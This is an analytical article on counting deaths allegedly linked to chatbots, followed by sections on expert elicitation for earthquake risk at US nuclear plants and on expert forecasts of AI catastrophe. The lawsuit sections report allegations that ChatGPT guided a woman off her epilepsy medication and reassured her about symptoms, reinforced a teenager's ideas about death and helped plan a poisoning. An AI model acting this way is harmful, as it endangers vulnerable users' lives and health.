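| Eight people and their attacker in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026 | ChatGPT | OpenAI had flagged the attacker's account but did not tell the police | April 2026 (seven suits) |
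| Bowen Wan, 31, in February 2026 | ChatGPT | It guided her in giving up her epilepsy medication | October 2026 |
| Mathias Habib, 15, in April 2026 | ChatGPT | It reinforced troubling ideas about life and death | October 2026 |

No court appears to have decided whether a chatbot caused any of these deaths. The families' cases in San Francisco were still undecided on 1 December 2026, when the broadcaster KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. In April a federal judge let a suit over the Adams case go ahead, but the ruling was about whether a similar case in state court should displace it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths*, 2026).

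OpenAI disputes both cause and responsibility. In the Raine case, it told the court that if anything "caused" the death, it was Raine's misuse of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. That argument is mainly about who should pay. Misuse doesn't rule out the product as a cause, because a person who misused it might still be alive if it had never existed. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that in suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information.

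On 14 October 2026, eight US states also sued OpenAI. They mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). A state could win on that point without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading" protections for young users and that no system can be perfect (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

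Counting lawsuits is a poor way to count deaths. The seven Tumbler Ridge suits concern one attack. In February, a California judge agreed to coordinate 12 cases against OpenAI. The court's order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists cases brought by Allan Brooks, Hannah Madden and Jacob Irwin, who are alive and are suing over psychological harm, but MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) described all 12 as wrongful death suits. James Gates, who sued in October, alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, and he also survived.

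The number of suits also depends on lawyers. The law firm Edelson offers free case reviews and charges clients only if they win, so more families may come forward as such firms become better known. Similarly, drug-safety agencies receive many more reports of a side effect after it gets publicity, including some about events years earlier.

### How incident databases count

Three public databases track AI incidents of all kinds.

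| | OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | AI Incident Database | MIT AI Incident Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | News articles | Reports that the public submits or editors find, mostly from the news | The AI Incident Database |
| Who selects | Software | Human editors | Nobody, but a language model sorts the incidents by type and severity |
| What counts | Events in which AI directly or indirectly led to harm, and hazards that could plausibly have done so | Alleged harm, or near harm, in which an AI system is implicated | The same |
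| Duplicates | Software groups articles about the same event | Editors file reports of the same event under one number | Depends on the editors' work |

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines an AI incident more strictly than the AI Incident Database does, because it requires AI to have led to the harm. But the OECD's monitor uses software that reads news articles, which can't establish that. In practice, an article about a lawsuit may be enough for either the monitor or the database to include a case.

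Totals from AI incident trackers still differ widely. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents for 2024 in the AI Incident Database, 56% more than in 2023, while the OECD's monitor can record hundreds in a month. The OECD's software scans far more articles than a small team of editors can read, and it includes hazards that harmed nobody. The MIT tracker can't show which total is better because it reuses the AI Incident Database's cases.

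All three depend on press attention. Bowen Wan died in February 2026 and Mathias Habib in April, but many reporters covered their deaths only after their parents sued in October. A database that dated incidents by their news coverage would show a cluster of deaths in October. A death that no relative connects with a chatbot, or that no journalist writes about, would probably never appear.

The databases show what kinds of harm people report, and they link to the original articles. They can't show whether deaths are becoming more common, because the numbers of users, journalists covering AI and lawyers looking for clients have all grown at the same time.

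### What OpenAI's figures cover

Developers can see conversations that never reach the news. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With more than 800 million weekly users, these shares come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. The groups overlap, so adding the two figures would count some people twice.

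The 0.15% measures distress that people express to ChatGPT, whether or not ChatGPT contributed to it. In US government surveys, about 5% of adults report having seriously considered suicide in the past year, so many such conversations would occur even if the chatbot had no effect. The weekly figure also can't be converted into a yearly one. The yearly total would be 1.2 million if the same people returned every week, and about 62 million if they were different people each time.

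OpenAI warns that its detection system produces false positives, and even a small error rate can greatly distort a count of something rare. Suppose that 800,000 people, or 0.10% of 800 million users, are planning suicide in a given week. If the system detects 80% of them, it flags 640,000. If it also wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else, that adds about 560,000, for a total of about 1.2 million. This matches OpenAI's estimate, but nearly half of the people flagged are not planning suicide, and the system has missed 160,000 who are. These error rates are invented, because OpenAI did not publish the real ones with its estimate.

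OpenAI estimated that recent changes to ChatGPT had cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%. It did not give the rate before or after, so outsiders cannot calculate how many people received such a reply. On deliberately difficult test conversations, its new model gave satisfactory replies 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI says error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary use. The clinicians who helped judge replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so whether a reply counts as unsatisfactory is partly a matter of opinion.

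### How many users would have died anyway

According to WHO, about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or roughly 9 in every 100,000. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users were like everyone else and the chatbot had no effect on them, the expected number of suicides among them would be

800,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 72,000 a year

That is about 1,400 a week. All of these people would have used ChatGPT within about a week of their deaths, and some would have talked to it about how they felt. A recent conversation by itself is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot contributed to a death. What the chatbot wrote and how the person responded matter much more.

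The total depends on how many people use chatbots and who those people are. The UN panel estimates that over a billion people use conversational AI each week. ChatGPT's users may differ from the world's population in age, sex, country and health.

| Weekly users | Suicides per 100,000 people a year | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 800 million | 6 | 48,000 |
| 800 million | 9 (about the world average) | 72,000 |
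| 800 million | 14 (about the US rate) | 112,000 |
| 1 billion | 9 | 90,000 |

None of these numbers is an estimate of deaths caused by chatbots, since the calculation assumes that chatbots cause none. Having only a few dozen lawsuits against 72,000 deaths also doesn't show that the problem is tiny, because most bereaved families probably never read the conversations, and few of those who do will sue.

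Suppose that in one year chatbots led to the suicides of 2,000 users who would otherwise have lived, and dissuaded 2,700 who would otherwise have died. Suicides among users would fall from 72,000 to 71,300. Someone who knew both totals exactly could calculate that chatbots had saved 700 lives on balance, but not that they had also caused 2,000 deaths. Nobody knows the total expected without chatbots precisely enough to calculate even the net effect, because raising the assumed suicide rate from 9 to 10 per 100,000 adds 8,000 deaths.

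A list of cases has a different bias. It can include people who died after using a chatbot, but someone who decided against suicide after using one has no reason to sue and is unlikely to make the news. The list could grow every year even if chatbots prevented more deaths than they caused.

### Judging a single case

Drug-safety bodies have long had to decide whether a medicine caused a particular patient's illness or death. Many use a scale from WHO and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which manages WHO's global database of suspected side effects.

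| Category | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing; no other explanation; the patient's response to stopping the drug fits; the effect is specific and recognised; if necessary, it returns when the patient takes the drug again |
| Probable | Reasonable timing; other causes unlikely; a reasonable response to stopping the drug |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but illness or other drugs could also explain the event |
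| Unlikely | Timing makes a connection improbable; other explanations are plausible |
| Conditional | Assessors need more data, or are still examining them |
| Unassessable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can add to it |

Bowen Wan's case fits this scale most easily because it involves a drug. Her parents say that ChatGPT first advised medical supervision but then drew up a plan for her to stop taking her epilepsy medication, and reassured her when she reported worrying symptoms. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* reports that the medical examiner attributed her death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and that the complaint cites a low level of the drug in her body.

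The first causal question is whether giving up the medication killed her. The timing fits, but she had had epilepsy for more than a decade, with frequent seizures, and people who take their medication also die this way, so "possible" seems right. The second question is whether she would have continued taking it without ChatGPT. She already wanted to reduce the dose because she feared it was affecting her in job interviews. But a doctor might have talked her out of it, and the alleged reassurances could have mattered most once the symptoms began. This step is also "possible", so the overall rating can be no higher. Until the court has examined the full conversations, a strict assessor might prefer "conditional".

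Mathias Habib's parents say he had no history of mental illness and that police identified long, personalised discussions with AI about philosophy as a contributing factor, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). If independent investigators confirmed both points, the argument for "probable" would be stronger than in Wan's case, because there would be fewer other explanations. For now, the evidence comes from the family's account, and suicide usually has several causes, some of which relatives may not know about. An assessor could therefore justify "conditional" or "possible" at most.

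The scale fits chatbots imperfectly. When someone has died, assessors cannot check whether stopping use leads to recovery. Suicide also has many possible causes, whereas a rare liver injury might point to a particular drug. And a chatbot's replies depend on what the user writes, unlike a drug's chemical composition, which is the same for everyone. Assessors would therefore need the whole conversation, including any attempts to direct the person to help, rather than extracts that one side's lawyers chose.

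Adding up the ratings would not give a death toll. The Uppsala centre cautions that its categories do not measure the probability of a connection or prove that one exists. A rating of "possible" could mean a 5% chance of a connection in one case and a 50% chance in another.

Court verdicts have the same limitation. In a US civil case, the plaintiff generally has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. If 30 families each had a 60% chance of being right that a chatbot caused the death, and juries assessed those chances correctly, all 30 would win, although the expected number of deaths caused by chatbots would be 18. If the chance in each case were 40%, none would win, although the expected number would be 12.

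### Judging the effect on a population

When many people receive a new vaccine, safety agencies calculate how many would have fallen ill anyway and compare that with the number who did. The figure of 72,000 comes from the first step of this method. There is no count of actual deaths among chatbot users to compare it with, because death certificates do not record chatbot use and developers do not generally know which of their users have died.

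Two disputes about medicines show the value of randomised trials, which don't need an outside base rate. In 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration pooled 24 trials of antidepressants in about 4,400 children and adolescents. About 4% of those taking the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those taking a placebo. No one in the trials died by suicide, but the difference led the agency to require its strongest warning.

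The second drug was varenicline, which helps people stop smoking. In 2009, after reports of suicidal behaviour among patients, the agency required the same kind of warning. Quitting can itself disturb mood, though, and a later trial of 8,144 smokers found no significant increase in serious psychiatric side effects. The agency removed the warning in 2016. Case reports had raised reasonable suspicions about both drugs, but the reports alone could not show which would be confirmed.

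A trial large enough to measure deaths would be enormous. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two yearly suicide rates, r₁ and r₂, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)²

If the rate is 9 per 100,000 in one group and 10% higher in the other, n is about 18 million people, followed for a year. No university could run a trial that large, but a company with 800 million users could come close by giving randomly chosen users a new model first and linking accounts to death registers. That would raise problems of privacy and consent. A trial that measured suicidal thoughts instead of deaths, as the antidepressant trials did, would need far fewer people.

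Lonely or depressed people may turn to chatbots because they are already unwell, so in a study without randomisation, heavy users could have a higher suicide rate even if chatbots helped them. Following the same people over time would help to show whether the illness or the heavy use came first, although a worsening illness could still cause both the heavier use and the death.

### What trials and health records have found

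The best evidence of benefit comes from a chatbot built for therapy. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to use a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks or to join a waiting list. Among people with depression who used Therabot, depression symptoms fell by about half on average, a much larger improvement than on the waiting list. But people on a waiting list know they are not being treated, which tends to make the treatment look more effective than it is. Staff also monitored the conversations and could step in, so the trial provides little evidence about teenagers who use general chatbots unsupervised.

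Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI studied ordinary use more directly in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning whether they used text or voice and what they talked about. People who used it more tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, but because participants chose how much to use it, loneliness may have led to the heavier use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT was better or worse than not using it.

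Neither trial could have measured an effect on suicide. At the world average rate, the expected number of suicides among 210 people in eight weeks is about 0.003. Under GRADE, evidence about symptoms or loneliness would be indirect evidence about deaths.

Health records cover people who are more seriously ill. In Denmark, Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients whose notes suggested that chatbot use might have had harmful consequences, most often by reinforcing delusions, and others who seemed to have used chatbots constructively. Clinicians do not routinely ask about chatbots, so the search probably missed some patients with such problems, and some of the 38 may not have been harmed by their chatbot use.

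The UN panel also reports that chatbots can reduce loneliness in the short term about as well as human interaction, and that studies have found harmful responses in 9% of interactions. Interpreting the 9% requires knowing which interactions were counted, because a rate from conversations that researchers designed to be difficult can't be applied to all chatbot use by a billion people.

### Whether there is an official estimate

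No official body appears to have published an estimate of how many deaths chatbots have caused or prevented. The UN panel lists the effects of AI on individuals as an evidence gap and describes the existing evidence as snapshots, such as case studies and documented harms. It has named child safety as a possible subject for a separate brief, and its next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027.

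The panel could already publish the number of separate deaths alleged in court, with a causality rating for each, and the number of suicides to expect among users if chatbots had no effect. It could not yet say whether chatbots have raised or lowered the number of suicides. It would need developers' records of who used a chatbot and how, matched with official records of who died, to determine that.

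## Why two expert studies of earthquake risk at US nuclear plants differed

Better records could settle some of the questions about deaths linked to chatbots, but large earthquakes are so rare in the eastern United States that collecting enough data on them could take centuries. Engineers at nuclear plants there have to rely on experts' judgments of the risk. In the 1980s, two groups consulted experts about the same plants and produced very different estimates.

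The studies came after the US Geological Survey advised that an earthquake like the one that struck Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886 could strike there again or elsewhere on the eastern seaboard. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US plants, paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California to study the 69 nuclear sites east of the Rocky Mountains. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which power companies fund, studied most of the same sites. Both groups published their main results in 1989.

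In 1993 the NRC, EPRI and the US Department of Energy (DOE), which has nuclear sites of its own, set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to settle how seismic hazard studies should be done. The committee's main conclusion was that such studies differ because of procedure, not earth science (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*). This is a strong conclusion given that the committee decided not to investigate which of the two studies had gone wrong, or where.

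### The size of the gap

Both groups estimated how often per year shaking at a site would exceed a given strength. Seismologists call this frequency the hazard, so their term, unlike IARC's, includes a probability.

The two studies ranked the sites in roughly the same order, according to the National Research Council, which reviewed the committee's work. But Livermore's mean hazard was consistently higher, by what the Council calls "orders of magnitude", which taken literally means a factor of at least 100. The medians were much closer, but Livermore's was still well above EPRI's at two of the three sites the Council plotted, and its range of uncertainty was much wider.

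The wider range explains why the means differed more than the medians. Livermore's estimates roughly followed a lognormal distribution, as DOE (1992) reported in an interim standard for its own sites. This means that their logarithms followed a bell curve, and for such a distribution

mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithms. If the 85th percentile is five times the median, the mean is 3.3 times the median. If the 85th percentile is 20 times the median, the mean is 65 times the median. Two studies could therefore agree exactly on the median and still differ by a factor of 20 in the mean, just because one set of experts was less certain or disagreed more. DOE set its safety targets in terms of the mean, so it could not ignore the difference.

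### How the two groups questioned their experts

Livermore first tried to explain the gap in 1987 and found three differences in the calculations. The groups had used different cut-offs for excluding small earthquakes and different models of ground motion (how strongly the ground shakes at a given distance from an earthquake), and only Livermore had adjusted for local site conditions. The differences in cut-offs and site conditions were partly differences in target quantity, which are fairly easy to correct. It was more puzzling that competent scientists with much the same data had chosen such different ground-motion models.

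One reason is that the groups used their experts differently. To map where earthquakes might start, Livermore questioned experts one by one, while EPRI put them into teams. For ground motion, Livermore asked each member of a panel to assign weights to a set of models, and deliberately kept discussion between them to a minimum. Its aims included preserving "the diversity of opinion between the experts", according to a document the NRC published, and its results therefore reflected the full range of the panel's views. EPRI instead had a few analysts at one consulting company hold workshops and then choose three models, so its results reflected what that small team found reasonable.

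In the early 1990s Livermore questioned ground-motion experts again, this time asking for their own estimates of shaking, with uncertainties, at particular magnitudes and distances. It merged the answers into one distribution. The National Research Council reports that after Livermore revised how it elicited judgments, the gap with EPRI shrank to "small factors". This is the best evidence that procedure caused the gap, since seismologists' knowledge is unlikely to have changed enough in a few years to account for a factor of 100. But Livermore changed both its questions and its way of combining the answers, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

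Some of the gap came from one expert, identified in the documents as LLNL-AE5. According to DOE, Livermore recognised that this expert's choice of ground-motion model could dominate the upper end of its results, particularly at sites on rock. Two critics questioned how the model's developers had adapted data from the western United States to the east. DOE also noted that the model fitted recorded eastern earthquakes particularly poorly at low frequencies.

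DOE plotted the mean hazard at its Savannah River site in South Carolina with and without this expert. It also plotted preliminary results from a newer Livermore study, which lowered the mean about eightfold for shaking at a fifth of the acceleration of gravity. DOE thought EPRI might have understated the uncertainty about ground motion, so EPRI's lower figures were not necessarily right either. As a stopgap, DOE relied mainly on the two studies' medians and added a factor to allow for the higher mean.

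### Three ways to pool five answers

Suppose five experts estimate the annual probability that shaking at a plant will exceed what its designers allowed for. Their answers are 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1 million, 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10 million. The three usual ways to pool them are:

- Arithmetic mean: (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅) / 5 = 0.0010121 / 5, or about 1 in 4,900.
- Geometric mean: (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅)^(1/5), or about 1 in 250,000.
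- Median: the middle answer, 1 in 1 million.

The arithmetic mean is about 200 times the median. The highest answer supplies 99% of it, and if the other four experts had all answered zero, the mean would still be 1 in 5,000. Changing one answer at a time shows what each formula responds to:

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 1 in 4,900 | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 1 million |
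| Highest answer becomes 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 45,000 | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Lowest answer becomes 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 4,900 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Highest answer left out | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |

The geometric mean is less sensitive to high answers but more sensitive to low ones. A single expert who answers zero makes it zero.

The arithmetic mean is sometimes the right formula. If exactly one of the five experts is correct, and each is equally likely to be that one, the probability of the shaking is the arithmetic mean of their estimates. A one in five chance that the risk is 1 in 1,000 by itself amounts to a risk of 1 in 5,000, whatever the other four believe. An insurer that covered many such plants and set premiums by the median would go bankrupt.

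The weak point is the assumption that each expert is equally likely to be right. If the first expert has only a 1% chance of being right, and the others share the rest equally, the mean falls to about 1 in 77,000, and the first expert's outlying estimate still accounts for over three-quarters of it. Two panels that disagreed only about this expert's credibility would publish figures nearly 16 times apart. Forecasts of AI catastrophe have the same problem.

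### What to do with an outlier

Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1998), in *Use of Technical Expert Panels*, call someone an outlier only if that person's interpretation is far from everyone else's and lacks support from data or reasoning that the other experts find solid. They describe an expert in an earlier study who was certain that a whole region of the United States would have earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the Mercalli scale, which means total destruction.

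On a panel of five, equal weighting would give this view a weight of one fifth. The committee instead treated the panel as a sample of all informed experts. If the expert who holds the view admits that perhaps one specialist in a hundred would agree, it gets a weight of one hundredth without anyone having to rule that it is wrong.

This avoids an embarrassing argument about who is the worst scientist, but it judges an estimate by how many experts agree with it, and a lone expert is sometimes right. The committee also advised that there is little point in reducing the weight of a low outlier, because low estimates hardly affect the mean. That is true, but it means nearly every such correction will lower the published hazard. Showing the results with and without the disputed expert, as DOE did, at least lets readers see how much the decision changes them.

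### Evaluators and a facilitator

The committee's main remedy was to change the role of experts on a panel. Budnitz and colleagues distinguish a proponent, who argues for a particular hypothesis, from an evaluator, who judges how credible all the competing hypotheses are. Proponents present their models and answer questions, but the panel consists of evaluators. A panelist who refuses to consider more than one model can lose their place.

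A small team called the technical facilitator/integrator runs the discussions and combines the results. The team "owns" the final estimate, meaning it must be able to explain and defend it. In the earlier studies, responsibility was shared so widely among experts, analysts and sponsors that some experts felt the results had little to do with them.

Each evaluator gives their own estimate, with its uncertainty, and then estimates what the whole community of specialists would conclude if they had all seen the same data and joined the same discussions. The facilitator then tries to ensure that the experts have the same information, are equally credible and together represent the wider community, so that weighting them equally is fair. If those conditions aren't met, the facilitator may use unequal weights, or may draw a combined curve by judgment and explain it.

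The aim is to get the experts to agree on a distribution that represents the range of informed opinion, even if they disagree about earthquakes. The committee found this kind of agreement much easier to reach. In its trial workshops, experts disagreed about which ground-motion model they would use if they could use only one, but their weightings of the whole set were similar.

Few sponsors can afford all this for every question, so the committee defined four levels of effort:

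| Level | Who makes the estimate | How they learn other experts' views |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An integrator (a person or small team) | By reading the literature |
| 2 | An integrator | By also contacting proponents and people with special data |
| 3 | An integrator | By also bringing them together to debate |
| 4 | A panel of evaluators, with a facilitator who combines their judgments | Through structured discussion and individual interviews |

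Independent reviewers check the work at every level. They examine both the science and how the team chose and questioned its experts. The committee strongly preferred that reviewers follow the more complex studies from the start, because a reviewer who first sees a study at the end can do little about a badly chosen panel except recommend starting again. The committee acknowledged that reviewers may lose their objectivity as they get involved. The National Research Council's panel had the same worry about reviewing the committee's own drafts, so it agreed to keep its dealings with the committee at arm's length.

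The NRC revised the central aim in 2012 because some people thought the instruction to represent the "informed technical community" meant taking an opinion poll. The aim is now to capture the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations", meaning the best estimate, the shape of the distribution around it, and its limits. This gives a well-argued minority view a better claim to be included, but someone still has to decide what is defensible.

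### Weighting experts by their test results

The mathematician Roger Cooke, who developed his method at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, takes a different approach. Experts answer test questions from their own field to which the analyst knows the answers and they don't. For each question, they give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. Their weights depend on how they do:

weight ∝ C × I if C is at least a chosen minimum, and 0 otherwise

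I stands for information, and is higher for experts who give narrower ranges. C stands for calibration. If an expert's percentiles are accurate, 5% of the true values should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and the 50th, 45% between the 50th and the 95th, and 5% above. With N questions, C is the probability that an accurate expert would stray at least this far from those shares by bad luck:

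C = P(χ² ≥ 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ))

Here the sᵢ are the shares the expert got, the pᵢ are the ideal shares, and χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom.

Suppose two experts each answer 20 questions, with ideal counts of 1, 9, 9 and 1. Expert A gets 2, 8, 9 and 1, for a calibration score of 0.83. Expert B is overconfident and gets 4, 6, 6 and 4, for a score of 0.006. Even if B's narrower ranges earn three times A's information score, A receives 98% of the weight, compared with half under equal weighting.

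Researchers disagree about whether this beats equal weights. To test it fairly, they have to set the weights using some questions and score the results on others. The simplest way is to leave out one question at a time, but that biases the test against Cooke's method. Removing a question raises the weights of the experts who got it wrong, which gives them more influence over the answer to that same question.

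The choice of score also affects which method ranks highest. If researchers multiply calibration by information, as Cooke's weights do, a method can rank highest by producing much narrower ranges, even if they are somewhat less reliable. That trade-off could suit someone forecasting sales, but it is less attractive for a nuclear plant, where the danger lies in the extremes.

Cooke's method would also be hard to apply to very rare shaking, because the available test questions concern earthquakes that instruments have recorded. An expert who does well on these questions may know no more than anyone else about a 1 in 1 million event. A test can still expose overconfidence or a poor model. Comparing LLNL-AE5's model with eastern records was an informal test of this kind, and the result was a better reason to distrust the model than its unpopularity. The committee also allowed unequal weights,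 but based them on how well an expert represented the community rather than on the expert's past accuracy.

### What later studies achieved

The most visible success is that the former rivals now share a model. EPRI, DOE and the NRC jointly sponsored *Central and Eastern United States Seismic Source Characterization for Nuclear Facilities*, a Level 3 study of where earthquakes may start, and how large and frequent they may be, in the region the rivals had once disagreed about. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, the NRC told companies to reassess the earthquake hazard at every operating US plant, and they did so with Level 3 studies, according to the NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018). Teams have also used the process for dams in British Columbia and for nuclear sites in South Africa, Switzerland and Japan.

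The committee had expected the big step up to come at Level 4, but the rules have changed somewhat with experience. The NRC now regards Levels 3 and 4 as giving regulators equal assurance, and finds that cost and effort rise most between Levels 2 and 3.

Despite careful procedure, the shared model's original estimates of the largest plausible earthquakes contained an error. *Updated Mmax Distributions for Seismic Hazard Analyses of Nuclear Facilities* reports that EPRI had to recalculate the estimates for eight zones in 2015.

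No one can show that the results are more accurate, either. The NRC concedes that no quantitative test can prove that a study has captured the full range of defensible views, and that experts' distributions may be too narrow. Waiting for earthquakes to test the results will not help much. If each of the 69 sites has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of experiencing some level of shaking, the expected number of times this happens across all the sites in 30 years is only about 0.2. If the true hazard were ten times higher, the expected number would be about two, and a single earthquake could cause both by shaking two sites.

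### Whether the process manufactures agreement

A process that rewards experts for converging could produce agreement that the evidence doesn't justify. Budnitz and colleagues warned that a consensus may come from negotiation and strong personalities, and told facilitators to make clear that a meeting has not failed if people still disagree. At the end of one of their workshops, a participant remarked, "It is astonishing how much everyone now agrees." The experts may have agreed because they had cleared up misunderstandings or because they were tired of arguing.

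The facilitating team has a lot of power over the outcome. It helps choose the panel, can propose removing a member for acting as an advocate, and decides whether an outlier counts in full. It could have trouble telling a scientist who holds out because they are right from one who is merely stubborn. Nobody can check the evaluators' second answers either, because they describe what a community would think after discussions it never had.

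Reviewers also face pressure to agree. The committee had allowed them to publish minority views, but in 2012 the NRC advised making every effort to avoid ending a project with a "minority view" on the review panel. Unanimity makes a review easier for a regulator to use, though less informative.

However, the rules produce a fuller record than a simple average does. Each expert must document both a personal estimate and a view of the community's, so readers can see who disagreed and why. Publishing the estimates from before and after the workshops would show how far the range had narrowed, and the experts could explain what new data or argument had changed their minds.

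The shared model has removed another safeguard, because a single joint study leaves no second study to check it against. The problem in the 1980s came to light only because two groups had studied the same plants separately. The committee's charter called for a method that would give comparable results when different organisations applied it independently. A regulator could test that by having two panels with no members in common study the same site, though it would have to pay for both studies.

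## Why experts differ on the probability of an AI catastrophe

There has never been an AI catastrophe, and estimates of its probability vary even more than those for large earthquakes in the eastern United States, where seismologists have at least a few past cases to work from. When researchers asked 22 well-informed people in 2023 how likely AI was to destroy civilisation by 2100, the answers ran from 0.0000001% to 65%.

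Researchers have made three substantial attempts to narrow or explain this disagreement, none from an official panel. The Forecasting Research Institute, an independent group, ran a tournament in 2022 and a smaller, more intensive debate in 2023. A team based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland surveyed experts in 2025.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either superforecasters, who have records of accurate forecasts, or experts on AI, nuclear war, climate change or pandemics. Over four stages, they made forecasts, joined teams, and revised their numbers and written reasons as they argued. Each team also wrote up its members' main arguments.

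Nobody can wait until 2100 to pay the winners. For distant dates, the organisers therefore asked participants to predict one another's forecasts as well as make their own, and rewarded those who came closest. They also gave prizes for good written reasons. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
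| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts, about 30 people, gave a probability of extinction by 2100 that was eight times the superforecasters' estimate. Their probability of extinction by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters'.

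Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did little to change either side's views. They suspect that participants mostly looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, since they would never face embarrassment over a forecast for 2100. As evidence, they note that the people most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The extreme forecasts can be explained without bias, because someone who fears systems that nobody has built yet should expect little harm soon and much more later, but the misjudgment of other people's views is harder to explain without it.

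Participants who were good at predicting others' answers tended to think catastrophe less likely. The median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.24% among the top-scoring fifth of the AI experts, compared with 3% among all the AI experts, but that fifth was only five people. The superforecasters scored better because they predicted one another's answers well, which may just mean that they belong to a small circle of people who often discuss forecasts.

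The superforecasters and experts may have differed partly because they expected powerful AI at different times. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters then put extinction by 2100 at 1%, up from 0.225% in their own earlier forecasts. The experts went from 2% to 6%, so their estimate was still six times as high. The superforecasters' increase may not be real, because the survey asked about human extinction without naming AI as the cause, and in the tournament they had already put extinction from all causes at 1%.

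The groups agreed more closely on what to do. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various threats to humanity, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters did so even though they thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100. They may have thought AI risk was underfunded relative to its size.

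### Checking the short-term forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

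They did worse on AI. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
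| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. If these were four independent tests, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four outcomes depend on progress in much the same language models, so they are closer to a single test, which would favour the experts by about three to one.

The superforecasters made up for this with better forecasts on other topics. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, for instance, but the experts overestimated it more. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

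The typical participant failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. This limits what the check can show about catastrophe, since a forecaster who always predicts no disaster will be right until one occurs.

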